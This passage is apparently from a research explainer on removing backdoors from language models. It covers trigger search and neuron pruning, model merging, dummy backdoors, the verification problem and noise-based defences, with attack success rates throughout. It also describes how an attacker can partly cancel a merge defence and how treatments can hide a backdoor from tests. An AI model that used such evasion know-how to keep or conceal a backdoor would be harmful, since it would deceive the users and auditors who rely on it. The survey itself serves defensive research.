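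They tested the method on two Llama 2 chat models, with five attacks for each payload:

| Payload | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or insulting replies | 7B | 28% | 2% |
| Negative or insulting replies | 13B | 52% | 3% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 7B | 82% | 7% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 13B | 85% | 26% |

The treated model lost relatively little ability. On a conversation benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.27 without a backdoor, 3.52 with one and 5.68 after treatment. Treatment was less effective in the case shown in the last row of the table, where roughly a quarter of triggered prompts still produced a refusal.

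*Backdoor Collapse* describes a method that also plants known backdoors, then fine-tunes the model to restore normal answers. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.4% after treatment.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method that first searches for a working trigger. It starts from the string "!!!" and swaps tokens until the model treats dangerous requests as it treats harmless ones. It then compares activations with and without the resulting string, picks out the neurons that respond most strongly to it (only about 0.1% of the total), and shrinks their weights to a small fraction of their original size.

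DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to below 3% across five models and four attacks, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On Llama-2-70B, which is nearly as large as Covenant-72B, it reduced the average from 57% to 7%.

The strings that DeCNIP found bore little or no relation to the planted triggers, and most were gibberish. As with other searches that start from a known payload, finding such a string doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Still, the planted triggers also mostly stopped working, so the treatment affected more than the strings from the search. This may be partly because it made the model better at refusing dangerous requests in general, which would help against a jailbreak backdoor but probably not against one that inserts security flaws into code.

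When Li and Kim undid the poisoned changes to the feed-forward layers a few at a time, the backdoor kept working until they had restored at least 12 consecutive layers. Pruning such a small share of neurons could still be enough if the few important ones are spread across many layers, since DeCNIP prunes every layer.

### Diluting the suspect with a clean model

Lethe, the method by Chen and colleagues, mixes the suspect with a clean model. Chen and colleagues had in mind a customer who sends a trusted pre-trained model to a company for fine-tuning and suspects that the company added a backdoor. The customer fine-tunes their own copy of the original on about 10% of the training data, then merges the two sets of weights. The simplest way to merge them is a weighted average:

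$$
\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}
$$

By default, Lethe interpolates between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, a Llama 2 model classified the emotion in short messages, and its backdoor required several trigger words to appear together. Lethe cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3% and raised accuracy from 91% to 93%. Merging alone cut the success rate to 13%, while the definitions alone left it at 98%. The most persistent backdoor was in a DeepSeek chat model, where the rate fell from 75% to 16%.

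An attacker who expects this treatment can partly cancel the merge by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored model's before handing over the model. Lethe then left attack success rates of 9% to 15%, higher than without the subtraction but still a large reduction.

### What a user of a volunteer-trained model has

| Method | What it needs | Whether a Covenant-72B user has it |
|---|---|---|
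| BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training | A description of the payload | Only a guess |
| Dummy backdoor | The type of payload | Only a guess |
| Li and Kim | About 200 clean examples | Yes |
| DeCNIP | A jailbreak payload | Only a guess |
| Lethe | A clean pre-trained model and clean task data | No clean model |

Lethe is the hardest to apply because the pre-training itself is suspect. Merging Covenant-72B with Llama-2-70B would probably ruin both, since their internal units don't correspond. A user could instead merge the final weights with an earlier checkpoint, though nobody has tested this. It might dilute a backdoor planted after that checkpoint, but would do little about one planted earlier.

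A user who doesn't know a backdoor's payload can guess several. They could plant one dummy backdoor for jailbreaks, another for insecure code and a third for political bias, then remove all three. Iwahana and colleagues suggest something similar but warn that it could take more compute and damage the model. The approach also covers only the payloads the user thinks of.

Li and Kim's method has the fewest requirements, so it's probably the best starting point. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that learns a common backdoor pattern from pairs of clean and backdoored models. A user could make such pairs from Covenant-72B by planting backdoors in copies of it, as Li and Kim do. However, the "clean" copies would still contain any backdoor a contributor had planted.

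### The verification problem

Researchers measured all these success rates by trying a trigger they had planted. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test. The user can check that the treated model is still useful, but a model that still has its backdoor would pass the same check.

The user can measure the success rate of a dummy backdoor but not that of the unknown one, so a treatment can appear to have succeeded while the unknown backdoor still works. In Iwahana and colleagues' test with mismatched payloads, the dummy trigger worked at most 2% of the time after treatment, while the unknown trigger still worked between 48% and 84% of the time.

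The missing measurement also makes the treatment harder for a user to apply. Li and colleagues keep a string from their search only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a user can't calculate that percentage. Li and Kim reset 3% of the channels in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger one. Someone treating a model ten times as large would have little basis for choosing a percentage. Resetting too few channels leaves the backdoor in place, and resetting too many damages the model for no benefit.

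In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this kind of accuracy loss in image classifiers. A widely used benchmark sets the strength of one pruning method by checking the attack success rate on test data, which Xu and colleagues call "an oracle". Pruning set this way lowered the accuracy of a classifier with no backdoor by 2.5 percentage points. Under a rule that did not use the attack success rate, the loss was 6.4 points.

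They also applied seven other treatments to clean classifiers. Six reduced accuracy, by between 0.1 and 5.7 points, and the seventh destroyed most of the classifiers. Precautionary treatment may therefore damage a volunteer-trained model that had no backdoor. The effect can be small, however. Lethe changed the accuracy of two clean language models by less than one point.

A treatment can also hide a backdoor from the available tests, as adversarial training and pirate training sometimes did in the sleeper agent experiments. The risk is greatest when the treatment and the test use the same signal. For example, BEEAR trains a model to resist changes to its activations, so a later search for such changes might find nothing even if the real trigger still worked.

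A better test would be to plant several different backdoors, use only some of them in the treatment, and check whether the rest are removed too. If a treatment that used jailbreak and insult backdoors also removed one that inserted insecure code, the user would have some evidence that it could remove a payload they hadn't thought of. The planted backdoors would still have been planted more recently than a contributor's, and would probably be easier to remove.

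An auditor who has found a working trigger is in a much better position. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses a known trigger to find the activation direction that carries the backdoor, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer write to that direction. For backdoors that inserted malicious code, this cut the success rate to 0%. The auditor can confirm such a result by trying the trigger again.

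The backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse dangerous requests, so removing it without protecting the refusal directions made the model more willing to give harmful answers. An auditor should therefore test an edited model's safety as well as its general ability.

### Adding noise to the input

Some defenses come with a proof that they neutralize a backdoor, so the user doesn't have to detect it or measure its success rate. Goldwasser and colleagues gave one in the same 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors. Instead of using the suspect classifier's answer to an input $x$, the user averages its answers to many slightly altered copies:

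$$
\tilde h(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\eta}\; h(x + \eta)
$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise of size up to $\sigma$. Suppose the input is a single number, the noise is uniform between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding $k$. The noisy copies of $x$ and of $x + k$ cover almost the same range if $k$ is small. Since $h$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, the two averages can differ by at most

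$$
|\tilde h(x+k) - \tilde h(x)| \le \frac{|k|}{\sigma}
$$

If the noise is 100 times as large as the trigger, the trigger can change the average by at most 0.01. This bound holds for any classifier, including one with an undetectable backdoor.

To choose $\sigma$, the user needs an upper bound on the trigger's size. If $k$ is larger than $2\sigma$, the two ranges don't overlap and the method guarantees nothing. But $\sigma$ can't be enormous, because the average would then include inputs that have different correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker who knows $\sigma$ and can make larger changes without being noticed can build a signature backdoor that mostly withstands the noise.

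Text has no obvious equivalent of a small amount of noise. A user could delete each token of a prompt with probability one half, which would leave a five-token trigger intact only about 3% of the time. But this would also make most requests unusable, and part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. If the trigger is a date or a topic, it can't be assumed to occupy only a few tokens, because the whole prompt may express it.

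### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues took a different approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their defenses rely on a known pattern in the correct answers and make no assumption about how the attacker built the model.

A simple example is a function $f$ that takes a string of bits and reports whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd. Write $x \oplus r$ for the string obtained by flipping the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a 1. Then for every $r$,

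$$
f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)
$$

Suppose a suspect model $h$ computes $f$ correctly on 99% of inputs, and $x$ may contain a trigger. The user picks a random $r$, runs $h$ on $x \oplus r$ and on $r$, and combines the two answers. Each of these inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that $h$ gets at least one wrong is at most 2%. If the user repeats this 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is less than one in ten million. The trigger has no effect because the user never runs $h$ on $x$ itself.

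Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for two broader groups of functions. For "Fourier-heavy" functions, combinations of odd-or-even rules like the one above, each with substantial weight, the user can build an entire replacement model with no backdoor. For functions close to a linear or polynomial formula in real numbers, the user can correct the answer to one input at a time, which takes less computation. Both methods need only black-box access and work even if the backdoor is undetectable.

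Nobody knows a comparable rule for text, so a language model's user can't work out the right reply to a request for computer code by combining the replies to two random prompts. The method could work for a narrow task such as multiplication, because $347 \times 912$ equals $(347 + r) \times 912$ minus $r \times 912$, but a calculator would be a better tool for that task alone.
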